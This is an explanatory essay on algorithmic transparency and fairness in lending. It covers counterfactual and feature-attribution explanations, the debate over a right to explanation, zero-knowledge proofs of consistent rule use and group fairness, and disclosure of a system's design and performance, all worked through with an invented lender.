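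They tried several measures on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and law school entrance exam scores. For each of five students, they asked what changes would have produced an average prediction. With ordinary squared distances, the answers included a race value of 0.3, and forcing race to be either 0 or 1 led to an impossible grade average of 8.4 for a student who had 2.7. The measure based on the MAD changed only the exam score, except that it also changed the race of the two Black students. One of them would have needed to be white and to score 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam. The explanation revealed that the network used race, but the student could not act on it.

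Image recognition researchers use almost the same technique to fool a classifier. They make a change to a picture that people can barely see but that causes the software to label it as something else. The altered pictures seem to lie slightly outside the range of real images. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual must describe a case that is possible as well as close to the original, and that nobody can yet guarantee this for complicated data such as photographs.

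### Feature attribution

Instead of naming a change, the lender could tell the applicant how much each input contributed to her refusal. LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, does this by imitating the decision rule in the neighbourhood of one case. It invents many applicants similar to the real one and runs them through the rule. It then looks for a simple model *g*, usually a short weighted sum, that minimises

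*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

Here *L* is the error that *g* makes in imitating the rule *f* on the invented applicants, π gives more weight to those who resemble the real applicant, and Ω penalizes complexity. The weights in *g* serve as the explanation.

If LIME approximates the lender's score, it recovers the formula, because the formula is already a weighted sum. If it approximates the decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the explanation depends on the size of the neighbourhood. The lender refuses southern applicants with incomes of €30,000, €35,000 and €40,000, so income seems not to matter within that range. Over a wider range, with incomes of €15,000, €25,000, €35,000, €45,000 and €55,000 weighted equally for simplicity, the lender approves the last two, and the best-fitting straight line rises by 0.3 for every extra €10,000. Wachter and colleagues likewise found that local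 models can give widely varying estimates of importance even when there is only one input.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It begins with a baseline, such as a typical applicant, and replaces the baseline's inputs one by one with those of the real applicant. Each input gets credit for the change that occurs when its turn comes. Since the order can matter, the method averages over all possible orders. For input *i*, the share is

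φᵢ = sum over *S* of |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where *n* is the number of inputs, *S* runs through every set of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the output when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

If the baseline is a northerner who earns €45,000 and scores 12 points, the southern applicant on €35,000 scores 5 points less. Income accounts for 2 of those points and postcode for 3, whichever is changed first. The order does change the explanation of the refusal. Lowering the income first leaves the baseline applicant with 10 points, which is still enough for the loan, so the refusal is attributed entirely to postcode. Changing the postcode first leaves 9 points, which is also enough, so the refusal is attributed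 entirely to income. Averaging the two orders attributes half of the refusal to each input, although postcode accounts for 60% of the lost points.

The shares add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline's, and an input the rule ignores gets a share of zero. Both properties are desirable, but neither determines which baseline to use. The next table breaks down the same score of 7 using three baselines, assuming the average applicant earns €40,000.

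| Baseline | Baseline score | Due to income | Due to postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northerner earning €45,000 | 12 | −2 | −3 |
| Average of all applicants | 9.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Southerner earning €45,000 | 9 | −2 | 0 |

A lender that wanted to avoid questions about postcodes could choose the southern baseline and still report correct figures. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes a sample method from the official notes on American credit rules, which compares an applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants. For a formula that adds up points, this method gives the shares in the middle row, so the lender would have to name the postcode as its main reason.

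Exact Shapley shares also take a lot of computation. A rule with 130 inputs has 2¹³⁰ possible sets of inputs, more than 10³⁹, so SHAP software usually relies on shortcuts or estimates. O'Shaughnessy reports that explanation methods often give conflicting explanations of the same model and that data scientists have no reliable way to choose between them. Even correct shares are a poor guide to action. The applicant who reads "income −2, postcode −3" cannot tell that changing either one alone would have got her the loan.

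### Which explanation the lender chooses

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) treats counterfactuals and lists of main reasons as versions of the same thing, since both highlight a few inputs for the applicant. Choosing those inputs gives the decision-maker power over the applicant. For example, the invented lender can truthfully tell every refused applicant from the south to earn more and never mention postcodes.

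Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals. This would work well for the southern applicant, who would hear about both income and address. But a rule with dozens of inputs can have a very large number of valid counterfactuals, so the lender would still have to choose which ones to give. Detailed explanations also reveal the rule. If the lender tells a southerner that she needs €45,000 and a northerner that he needs €30,000, the two of them can compare letters and work out exactly whom the lender approves. That does not matter if the lender should have published its formula anyway, but a lender with a good reason for secrecy has to limit what it explains.

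### Recourse

An applicant has *recourse* if she can turn a refusal into an approval through something she can do. A counterfactual may not offer recourse. Wachter and colleagues concede that a single counterfactual may point to a correct fact that the person cannot change, even when changing something else would have helped her. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) addresses this by searching only among changes that a person could make and looking for the easiest.

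Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan raise the harder problem that an action taken to change one input may also change others. Suppose the southern applicant moves north because the lender told her that a northern address would have been enough. She has to change jobs, and the new one pays €28,000. She now scores 5.6 + 3 = 8.6 and is refused again. The counterfactual was true only if her income stayed the same.

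Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats inputs as independent. One of their defences is that people can use counterfactuals to check their records for errors, which can reasonably be treated as independent, since a typing mistake in the income field does not alter the postcode. They add that an accurate causal model would be hard to build and hard to explain to a layperson. The argument about errors is convincing for someone who wants to contest a decision, but much weaker for someone about to move house in the hope of a better one, because moving could change other inputs too.

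Which change is easiest for her also depends on facts about her life that the lender does not have. Moving may be easy for a student but impossible for a woman who looks after her parents. Vredenburgh thinks it would be too expensive for decision-makers to tailor every explanation, and proposes free access to experts and advocates instead. She mentions Indiana, which automated its welfare eligibility checks. Claimants received notices that cited a "failure to cooperate", and they no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which form or signature was missing.

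An expert could also warn the applicant against changes that satisfy the rule without improving her finances. Vredenburgh's causal explanations are meant to help with this by showing people what makes borrowers repay. Acting on them does not guarantee a loan, though, if the lender's formula scores applicants on something else.

### Do explanations take the grounds for granted?

Loi and colleagues object that counterfactuals and similar explanations don't show why the lender judges people by these inputs. The applicant learns how she did on income and postcode, but has to take for granted that they are proper grounds for the decision. A counterfactual can be given even when the reason for a decision is a bad one. For example, a lender that approved only Capricorns could give every refused applicant a true, short and easily understood explanation.

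Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, describes a mortgage applicant refused because of a short loan history. The lender might count loan history because it indicates responsible borrowing, or because it correlates with wealth. The second reason is arguably less fair and more likely to entrench inequality, but the counterfactual is the same in both cases.

Wachter and colleagues can reply that they designed counterfactuals to help one person act, not to justify the whole system. They also say that large-scale statistics are probably better than individual explanations for uncovering systematic bias. Loi and colleagues accept that explanations can empower individuals in some settings, and their proposal, design publicity, addresses the public's demand for a justification that does not depend on anyone's personal interests. So the two sides disagree less than they seem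 to. The objection does apply to a lender that presents a counterfactual as proof that it treated the applicant fairly.

The applicant, like the public, has a use for the grounds of a decision, because she may want to contest them as well as the facts. If the lender tells her that a northern address would have been enough, she can ask what her address has to do with repaying a loan, even though the lender has not defended using it. O'Shaughnessy quotes an officer of one creditor who thinks that having to state reasons disciplines the people who build models, because they must ask whether they are "comfortable telling the world" what they rely on. The lender escapes this discipline if it can always choose to mention income instead. An explanation can therefore help people challenge bad grounds, provided the lender does not decide alone which grounds to disclose.

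Vredenburgh's normative explanations avoid the objection because they must include reasons for the rule. They are also much less personal. If the lender has a defence of the postcode bonus, it would be the same for every applicant, and the lender could publish it once.

### Is there a right to an explanation?

Several philosophers doubt that such interests establish a right. Taylor accepts that explanations would be valuable but sees three obstacles. First, it may be impossible to identify what made the difference to a complex system's decision. Second, people often want reasons, which a machine does not have. Third, the right would require banks, hospitals and governments to reveal far more than anyone ever asked bank managers or actuaries to reveal. She recommends evaluating the systems' effects on people instead, but admits it is unclear how well this would protect an individual's autonomy.

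The first obstacle looks smaller than Taylor suggests. Wachter and colleagues found counterfactuals for neural networks without understanding the networks' internal workings, although the examples were small. As for the second, the lender's formula has no reasons of its own, but somebody chose to include the postcode or decided to keep it after a training algorithm selected it. Taylor accepts that a system's decisions may reflect the reasons of the organisation behind it, but objects that organisations usually hide those reasons. A right to explanation would require organisations to stop hiding them, so this is hardly an argument against having one.

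Savulescu, Babic and Cohen distinguish *motivating* reasons, which actually moved someone to act, from *normative* reasons, which would justify the act. They argue that an effective explanation should supply motivating reasons, and that methods which explain a black box after the fact are meant to do this but provide normative reasons at most. Such a method might attribute a refusal to low income, which would be a respectable reason, when the model's decision depended on something else.

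Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that for most decisions such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They grant that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right. How rare they are is partly an empirical question. If a clerk mistypes an applicant's income, the group statistics stay almost unchanged, and the applicant may be the only person who could notice the error if told that her income was decisive.

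Cordasco and Véliz keep the right but narrow it. They argue that an explanation serves self-advocacy only if it is true and the person can check it. Where decision-makers have to discover their criteria as they go along, as an experienced recruiter might, they argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy, so requiring full explanations would make decisions worse. People may still be owed full explanations for reasons of legality, fairness or trust. The argument has little bearing on the invented lender, which fixed its criteria in advance and could explain them without losing accuracy. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, would ask for an understanding of why a decision is correct. They think this does more for fairness, and for people's ability to contest decisions and plan, than openness about how the algorithm works.

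#### The cost to accuracy

Other critics, whose case Buijsman (2026) summarises in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, think that accuracy should come first. Alex London, for instance, points out that doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work, and that a more explainable but less accurate system would leave some diseases undiagnosed. Buijsman replies that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions, because people usually decide with its help. He cites an experiment in which participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Those without help were right 55.5% of the time. Those who saw the output of a system that was 86% accurate were right 53.9% of the time, mainly because they kept their own answer 72% of the time when they disagreed with the system. This is good evidence that accuracy alone is not enough, but it does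 not show that explanations would have helped, and Buijsman concedes that current methods fall short of that goal.

Vredenburgh expects the burdens of explanation to be bearable because people rarely need every detail. For example, to detect welfare overpayments, the Australian government used an algorithm that spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. As a result, seasonal workers who had earned nothing for months received debt notices. Once campaigners had publicised the general method, people could correct mistakes without a detailed account of their own case. For high-stakes decisions that impose harms or withhold entitlements, Vredenburgh would forbid systems so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply with the rules. She would accept more abstract explanations where an institution distributes benefits.

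#### Machines and human deciders

London's remark about doctors raises the question of whether critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, thinks they often do. They want software to reveal how it reached its conclusion, but they accept a plausible account from a human decision-maker without asking to see the workings of her brain. Esposito would drop this double standard and treat explanation as a form of communication. The applicant needs an answer she can understand, question and respond to, even if it doesn't reproduce the calculation.

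This describes fairly well what people accept from one another, but an answer can keep a conversation going and still be false. An underwriter who rejects an applicant because of her accent may sincerely believe that the reason was her income. Treating people and algorithms equally could therefore just as well mean demanding more of people. Vredenburgh's right applies to any powerful institution that people cannot avoid, whether or not it uses computers. She thinks that requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for human decision-makers. Taylor reports that Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a higher standard of transparency for machines than for people.

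A practical reason to ask more of software than of an underwriter is that software is easier to test. The lender can rerun the southern applicant's file with a northern postcode and see whether the decision changes, but an underwriter cannot forget her first decision and repeat it with one fact altered. A flaw in a formula also affects more people than one underwriter's prejudice, because the lender applies the formula to everyone.

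Buijsman suggests a division of labour that would avoid having to explain the software. A person makes the decision and can defend it without referring to an opaque system, which only assists. At the lender, an underwriter could decide from the file while a neural network flags missing documents or unusual entries. If the network instead recommended a refusal for the underwriter to approve, she would have to find reasons for a conclusion she had not reached herself.

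## Proving that a hidden rule was applied and is fair

A lender that explains its decisions reveals part of its rule, even if it doesn't publish the whole rule. *Accountable Algorithms* argues that a lender can prove some kinds of fairness while keeping the rule secret. Engineers have to design the system to allow such proofs from the start, because they can do much less once it is running.

Kroll and colleagues start from procedural regularity, which they trace to the principle in American constitutional law that rules must apply generally and not target individuals. For the invented lender it amounts to four guarantees:

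- The lender used the same rule for every decision.
- It settled and recorded the whole rule before it knew who would apply, which makes it harder to write the rule against a particular person.
- Anyone who has the rule and an applicant's data can reproduce the decision.
- If chance plays a part, nobody with an interest in the result controls the random input.

### Commitments

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope that the lender leaves in public view. Nobody can read the rule inside (*hiding*), and the lender cannot swap it for another (*binding*). Players of the board game Diplomacy do something similar when they write down their moves before anyone reveals them, so that nobody can adapt to the others' moves.

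A scheme that Torben Pedersen published in 1991 shows how numbers can do the work of an envelope. All calculations use remainders after division by a huge prime number. Everyone knows two numbers, *g* and *h*, but nobody knows which power of *h* equals *g*. To commit to a number *m*, the lender picks a random number *r* and publishes

C = gᵐ × hʳ

To open the commitment later, the lender reveals *m* and *r*, and anyone can recompute C. The scheme is hiding because every other value of *m* would give the same C with some other *r*, so C alone gives no information about *m*. It is binding because a lender that could open C in two ways could work out which power of *h* equals *g*, and no known method does that in a reasonable time on today's computers.

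The invented lender could commit in this way to its two weights and its cut-off. Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing commitments somewhere that fixes the date, such as a newspaper. If an applicant later sues, a court can order the lender to open them. But a dishonest lender might have committed to gibberish, or might claim to have lost the random numbers. The court could then punish it and assume the worst, but would still not know what rule it had used. Kroll and colleagues use zero-knowledge proofs to prevent this.

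### Zero-knowledge proofs

Suppose the lender has committed to its income weight of 2 with C₁ = g² × hʳ and to its postcode weight of 3 with C₂ = g³ × hˢ. The southern applicant who earns €40,000 has an income of 4 units and no northern postcode. She knows neither weight, but she can calculate

C₁⁴ × C₂⁰ = g⁸ × h⁴ʳ

which is a commitment to her own score of 8. This works because multiplying commitments adds the numbers inside them.

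Now the lender tells her that she scored 8. To check this, she divides her result by g⁸ and calls what is left D. If the lender has told the truth, D equals hᵉ for an exponent *e* that the lender knows, namely 4*r*. If it has lied, it knows no such exponent. The lender cannot simply show her *e*, because she could then work out *r* and open the commitment to the income weight. It can prove that it knows *e* as follows:

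1. The lender picks a random number *k* and sends her T = hᵏ.
2. She replies with a random number *c*.
3. The lender sends back *z* = *k* + *c* × *e*.
4. She checks that hᶻ = T × Dᶜ.

A lender that could answer two different values of *c* for the same T could subtract one answer from the other and calculate *e*. So a lender that does not know *e* can prepare an answer for at most one value of *c*. If she chooses from 2¹²⁸ values, the lender has practically no chance of guessing which one she will choose.

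She also learns nothing about *e* from the exchange, since she could have made up the same sort of messages alone by choosing *c* and *z* first and then calculating the matching T = hᶻ/Dᶜ. The exchange convinces her only because the lender had to send T before it saw *c*. If a scrambling function computes *c* from T instead, the lender can publish the proof and anyone can check it later.

In this example the score reveals the secret weight, because a southerner who gets 8 points for 4 units of income can work out that the weight is 2. A more careful lender would prove only that her score is below 9. With whole-number scores, this means that 8 minus her score is not negative. The lender commits to the binary digits of that difference and proves that each digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the difference, which would be impossible if the difference were negative.

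Outsiders checking decisions about other people must not see those people's data either. Kroll and colleagues therefore propose that the lender publish, for each decision, commitments to the rule, the applicant's data and the result, with a proof that applying the sealed rule to the sealed data gives the sealed result. If the commitment to the rule is the same for every decision, the lender used the same rule each time. This would expose the waiver for the manager's cousin, because the lender could not produce a valid proof for his approval without falsifying his data.

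The lender could also prove properties of the rule, for instance that an applicant of the other sex would have received the same score, or that the rule uses only certain inputs.

### Fair random choices and the visa lottery

Random selection makes cheating easier to hide. An official who draws lots by computer can rerun the program until a friend wins, trying thousands of draws in minutes. Publishing the code and data would not expose this, because an honest program also gives a different result every time. *Accountable Algorithms* mentions an employee of an American lottery association who installed software on the computer that drew the numbers and used its output to buy winning tickets.

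The remedy starts with a *seed*, a short random number from which the program calculates all the others it needs. The same seed always gives the same result, so anyone who has it can repeat the draw. But whoever chooses the seed controls the outcome, so several parties should contribute to it. An official could first commit to a sealed number. Somebody then draws a second number in public, and the program combines the two. The official cannot change the sealed number to suit the public one, and anyone who rigs the public draw does not know the sealed number. The official must also fix the order of the applications before the draw, or he could rearrange them until a favoured applicant lands in a winning position.

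Kroll and colleagues apply all of this to the lottery through which the United States grants 50,000 immigrant visas a year to people from under-represented countries. The State Department groups applicants by country of birth and puts each group in random order. A statutory formula determines how many people to take from the top of each list, and officials then check whether the winners are eligible. Some applicants suspect that the government favours its friends. That suspicion can endanger the winners, since people at home may conclude that they secretly worked for the United States. In the lottery for 2012, programming errors and lax management led the department to announce incorrect results.

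Publishing the program would not help, because it takes its random numbers from the operating system, so nobody can repeat the draw. Publishing the applications would expose people who do not want anyone to know they applied. The department could publish anonymous record numbers instead, but officials could assign the winning numbers to their favourites afterwards.

The redesigned lottery would work like this:

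1. Long before the draw, the department publishes a commitment to its program in the government's official journal, and fixes its own random number.
2. It publishes commitments to the applications.
3. A public ceremony or independent organisations supply another random number, and the program combines the numbers into a seed.
4. The department announces the winners, with a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed program, applied to the sealed applications with this seed, picks exactly these people.
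5. An oversight body inspects the program to check that it follows the statute.

Winners could then show that chance selected them, and losers could check that nobody rigged the draw. Kroll and colleagues concede in a footnote that the department could still add invented applicants and give their visas to whomever it likes. Preventing this takes further techniques, which researchers have developed for secure electronic voting.

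The method suits the lottery unusually well. The statute already makes the rule public, so the secrecy protects only the applicants. A fair draw is also most of what people can ask of a lottery, whereas the lender's applicants can ask for more.

### What procedural regularity leaves open

Suppose the lender commits to its formula and proves for each of its thousand decisions that it used that formula. Among the applicants who would repay, it approves 90% of group A and 60% of group B. The proofs are still valid, including those for the 100 applicants in group B who would repay but whom it refuses, because it applied the same formula to everyone. The lender could also prove that changing an applicant's ethnic group never changes the decision, since the formula uses the postcode and not the group.

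Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not guarantee good policy. Procedural regularity meets the demand for consistency but does little to meet the other four demands for fairness.

Even consistency is worth less when nobody can read the rule. A lender's secret rule might contain a clause approving anyone with a certain postcode, sex and month of birth. Kroll and colleagues warn that such a combination can single out one person in a tax audit, and a manager could use one to favour a cousin. Fixing the rule early does not prevent this, because the manager already knows the cousin's details. The lender could show that there is no such clause by proving that its formula uses only income and postcode. It would then have to name its inputs, and applicants could object to the use of postcode, which might help them more than the proof of consistency.

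### Similar treatment for similar people

Later researchers have tried to prove that a secret model is fair as well as consistently applied. An early system, *Confidential-PROFITT*, proves that a company trained its decision trees with an algorithm designed for fairness. The proof is weak evidence of fairness if the company chose the training data to make the test easy.

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, instead give each customer a certificate for her own case. Their standard is *individual fairness*, the idea that similar people should get the same decision. If *x*\* is the applicant's data and *f* the model, the certificate reports a number ε such that

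*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*\*) for every *x* within distance ε of *x*\*

The distance ignores protected traits such as race and sex. A large ε means that people of any race or sex whose other data resemble hers would get the same answer. To find ε, the software goes through every combination of protected traits, looks for the nearest point where the decision flips, and keeps the smallest distance. Proving the exact distance would take too much computation, so the certificate gives a lower bound.

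This approach needs no test data and no auditor, but the customer must know that the company committed to one model before using it. Yadav and colleagues rely on existing commitment schemes for this and did not implement one.

The lender's formula shows a problem with the measure. It ignores ethnic group, so ε depends only on how close the applicant is to the cut-off. If the postcode stays fixed, a southerner who earns €44,000 is €1,000 away from a different decision, and one who earns €15,000 is €30,000 away. The second applicant would get a much better fairness certificate merely because her income is further below the cut-off. People who live in different regions also count as different under the certificate, so anyone who thinks that postcodes should not matter would have to add them to the list of protected traits.

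### Equal treatment of groups

To prove group fairness, a lender has to show that some gap between groups is below a public limit. The lender's gap in approval rates is 66% − 35% = 31 percentage points. In principle, it can count approvals in secret by proving the model's decision for each test case and adding each approval to a sealed counter for that group. It then proves that the two rates differ by less than the limit. Deciding where the test cases should come from is the hard part.

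#### No test cases

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, do without test cases. They calculate a bound from the model's weights and some summary statistics about the population, which might come from a census. For logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, the bound is

¼ × |sum of *w*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ| + ½ × sum of |*w*ᵢ|*Δ*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of input *i*, *δ*ᵢ is the difference between the two groups' averages for that input, and *Δ*ᵢ is the furthest that anyone lies from the average of their own group. For neural networks they derive a similar bound layer by layer. Because the model never has to process any cases, the proof is fast even for large networks. If no public statistics exist, a third party can compute them from private data and prove that it did so correctly.

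For the invented lender, suppose both groups earn €40,000 on average and all incomes lie between €10,000 and €70,000. The groups differ by 0.6 in the share of northerners, so the first part of the bound is ¼ × 3 × 0.6 = 0.45. The second part is ½ × (2 × 3 + 3 × 0.8) = 4.2. The total is 4.65, which is useless as a guarantee because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

The lender could easily improve its result by dividing both weights and the cut-off by 100, which lowers the bound to 0.0465. It would still approve exactly the same people, so the approval rates would stay at 66% and 35%. The bound falls because it concerns the model's average output, and the division moves all the outputs close to 50%. Zhang and colleagues report that the bound closely tracks the measured fairness of models in their experiments, so it may be informative about models trained in the ordinary way.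 But a regulator should not rely on it when the lender has a reason to cheat, at least without a further proof about the final decisions.

#### Test cases drawn by lot

In *AudiFair*, Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) test the model before anyone uses it on real people. The company first commits to its model. Joint coin tosses, like those that produce the seed in the visa lottery, then help generate the test data so that neither side can manipulate it, and the company proves that its model passes. The company must commit before the test data is generated because, as Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, a property proved on test data that the company already knew need not hold on fresh data.

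Even when test data are drawn honestly, the result of a fairness test can depend on the population they are drawn from. If incomes do not depend on ethnic group, the lender's approval rates imply that it approves about 76% of northerners and 25% of southerners. With test data in which half of each group lives in the north, the approval rate would be about 51% for both groups, and the lender would pass. But 80% of its real applicants from group A live in the north, compared with 20% of those from group B, so the real applicants would still face a gap of 31 points between the groups' approval rates.

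#### Real applicants

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) avoids this problem by checking the decisions that people actually received. The company first commits to its model and proves that the model is fair on data the company chooses. Each applicant then sends the company her data, receives a signed decision, and sends an auditor a commitment to both, after which she has no further part in the audit. Later the company commits to its records of all the decisions and proves that the gap between the groups is small enough. The auditor picks records from each group at random, and for each one the company proves that the committed model made the decision and that the record matches what the applicant sent.

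A small sample is enough because a company has to falsify many records to hide a large gap. Moving the gap by an amount ε requires false records for at least a share ε/2 of one group. If the auditor checks *n* records from each group, the chance of catching the company is therefore at least

1 − (1 − ε/2)ⁿ

Suppose the limit is 15 percentage points. The invented lender would have to hide 16 of its 31 points by falsifying at least 8% of one group's records, or 40 out of 500. If the auditor checks 100 records per group, the lender's chance of escaping detection is at most 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. Franzese and colleagues check 7,600 records in all, so a company that hides a single percentage point has about a 5 in a billion chance of escaping detection. The sample does not have to grow with the number of applicants.

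The method works only if the company, the auditor and the applicants do not collude, and if the applicants are real and give true information. The proof convinces only the auditor who takes part in it, so everyone else has to trust the auditor. The lender would also have to ask applicants for their ethnic group, which it does not do now. In the first step, the company makes its model fair by setting a separate cut-off for each group, which the law may forbid.

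#### Size and cost

The systems differ a great deal in the models they can handle and the time they take.

| System | Data behind the proof | Model tested | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof, by Yadav and colleagues | One applicant's own data | Neural networks with up to about 130 parameters | 1.17 minutes per applicant on a German credit data set |
| FairZK, by Zhang and colleagues | Averages and ranges for each group | Neural network with 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
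| AudiFair, by Masserova and colleagues | 10,000 generated test cases with 10 inputs each | 100 decision trees of depth 3, whose results the model adds up | 42 seconds to prove, 2 seconds to verify |
| OATH, by Franzese and colleagues | Decisions about real applicants | Logistic regression | 0.23 seconds per applicant, plus about 5,000 seconds for the audit |

Franzese and colleagues also estimate that proofs for an image-recognition network with 42.5 million parameters would take 9.7 seconds per decision when the work is spread over a million decisions, or 112 days of computing in total. FairZK handles a network of similar size in under six minutes, but what it proves is less directly connected with what happens to applicants. For a credit model made of small decision trees, AudiFair's 42 seconds would be little burden for a bank.

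### What the proofs take for granted

In all these systems, someone still has to choose the measure of fairness. The invented lender could prove that approved applicants repay at nearly the same rate in both groups without disclosing the measures on which it looks worse. Kroll and colleagues leave the choice of measure to policymakers. A lender that makes the choice itself owes people a justification, which a proof can't provide.

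Cryptography also cannot supply the missing repayment records of refused applicants, so the lender cannot prove its true positive rates from its own files. In *Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback*, Das, Sharma and colleagues (2025) study how an auditor could obtain this information cheaply, given costs such as credit assessments.

#### False inputs

A proof shows that the lender calculated correctly from the data in its files, but that data may be wrong. If a clerk types €14,000 instead of €41,000, the lender can prove that it correctly applied its rule to an applicant who earns €14,000. She can discover the mistake only if the lender opens the commitment to her data. If the cousin and the manager agree to record a false income of €60,000, his approval also comes with a valid proof, and he has no reason to challenge it.

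False entries can also distort group statistics. Suppose the lender itself records each applicant's ethnic group, and it lists 40 approved members of group A as members of group B and 40 refused members of group B as members of group A. On paper, it now approves 290 of 500 applicants in group A and 215 of 500 in group B. The recorded gap in approval rates has shrunk from 31 percentage points to 15, although no decisions have changed.

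OATH prevents this trick, because the applicants send the auditor commitments to their own data. But it assumes that applicants do not lie, and relies on legal penalties to keep them honest. That assumption is fairly realistic for income, since banks ask for payslips anyway. Ethnic group is harder to verify, and some people will refuse to state it.

#### Retraining and changing applicants

A commitment binds the lender to one version of its rule, which helps guard against quiet substitutions. Kroll and colleagues report that officials in many American jurisdictions ran updated, uncertified software on voting machines instead of the version inspectors had certified. If every decision must come with a proof that refers to the certified version, such a switch can be detected.

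A lender that retrains its model for legitimate reasons needs a new commitment and a new fairness proof each time. Each proof takes only 42 seconds to compute, so computing time doesn't prevent a lender from doing this every quarter, but it also needs fresh test data each time. The process is harder for models that change constantly. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) ask what an auditor can still reliably establish when owners keep adapting their models, for instance to changing financial markets.

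A proof can also go out of date while the rule stays the same. If more members of group B apply from the south next year, the same formula will give the group a lower approval rate. Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason to certify a model on the data it receives in use, in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, the published version of OATH. AudiFair's certificate comes before the first real applicant, so applicants don't need to be involved, but it cannot reflect such changes. A regulator could reasonably ask for both a certificate before launch and regular checks on real decisions afterwards.

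### Larger models and real use

Proofs now exist for much larger models than these, but each covers a single output. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that takes 15 minutes on graphics processors to prove one output of a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving the 7,600 sampled decisions of an OATH audit one after another would take 79 days. Companies that use language models to judge applicants therefore cannot yet prove group fairness quickly this way, although many credit models are small enough for quick proofs.

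*ZK-SR117* (2026) comes closer to banking practice. It tests a proof of the approval gap on 32,768 real American mortgage applications from 2022. It splits them into 32 batches that each take less than four seconds to prove, and the combined result is within 0.3 percentage points of the true gap. A random number determines which applications are sampled, to stop banks from choosing favourable ones. The paper also maps nine elements of American bank supervision, including calibration and robustness, to statements that a bank could prove. This wider scheme is still a proposal, and the mortgage test was a research demonstration on past applications.

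There is less evidence of use by companies. Oasis Labs' *The Future of Responsible AI* describes a system, designed with Meta AI, that uses zero-knowledge proofs and other privacy techniques to assess the fairness of AI models on a scale of millions of users. This is a company's account of its own product, and it concerns a firm's assessment of its models rather than a proof that a refused borrower can check herself.

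## Disclosing purpose, design choices and measured performance

A lender can prove that it applied the same secret rule to everyone without giving them a reason to accept it. Loi and colleagues therefore propose design publicity, which means disclosing a system's purpose and performance. People could then argue about whether the lender's decisions are justified, even if they could not follow the calculation.

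### Explaining a system by its purpose

The proposal builds on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the design stance. We can often explain what a thing does by its intended purpose, without knowing its mechanism. A chair has legs and a seat of a certain shape because its maker wanted it to be stable and comfortable. Kroll, the lead author of *Accountable Algorithms*, applied this idea to software, arguing that understanding an algorithm includes knowing why its makers designed it "in that particular way instead of some other way". This kind of explanation is possible even for a model with millions of parameters, because it concerns choices that people made.

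Loi and colleagues divide the disclosure into four parts.

*Value transparency* covers the system's goals, the moral constraints on them and whom the goals benefit, if this is not obvious. The people who built the system and the people who use it should have the same goals. If a vendor designed the lender's model to maximize loan sales, while the lender says it uses the model to lend responsibly, it is unclear who can answer for the results.

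*Translation transparency* means disclosing how designers turned a goal into a measurable quantity. For example, an airline that wants to predict which customers it will lose has to define a lost customer. It could count everyone who brought in no revenue for a year, or leave out those who kept flying on free promotional tickets. The two definitions produce different models. Fairness needs a definition too, and the designers have to say which one they adopted.

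*Performance transparency* covers how the designers tested the system, on which data and with what results. The data matter because a model that works in Brazilian hospitals may fail in Japanese ones.

*Consistency transparency* means proof that every decision followed the same rules. Cryptography can supply this proof even when the rules are secret. This form of transparency concerns how people use the model rather than the model itself. If the lender retrains its model, it should announce the change and justify it by a considerable improvement in performance.

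In the paper's main example, a stadium's owners are considering face recognition at the entrance to prevent terrorist attacks. They also want the system to be reliable and fair, and to disrupt matches as little as possible. The vendor discloses that the software compares visitors' faces with a database of pictures of terrorists. The software gives equal weight to turning away an innocent visitor and admitting a terrorist, so it maximises the share of correct decisions. The vendor defines fairness as equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across race and gender groups. It also publishes the software's results on these measures, along with details of the training pictures and the conditions in which the software works best, such as good lighting.

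Each disclosure gives critics something to dispute. Security experts may object that admitting a terrorist is far worse than turning away a fan, and campaigners may point to racial bias in the way the authorities compiled the database. To see why the first objection is serious, suppose 50,000 people attend and one is a terrorist. Software that admits everyone makes one mistake and is right 99.998% of the time. Software that catches the terrorist but also stops ten innocent fans makes ten mistakes, so it ranks lower on the vendor's measure. Admitting everyone also meets the fairness standard, because the software then stops no innocent person and catches no terrorist from any group. Someone who knew only that the owners wanted to prevent attacks could not have spotted this problem.

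### The lender's declaration

The invented lender could publish a declaration like the one below, and each part would invite questions.

| Part | What the lender publishes | What a critic might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Value | It wants to lend profitably without putting either ethnic group at a disadvantage | Who benefits from the profit? |
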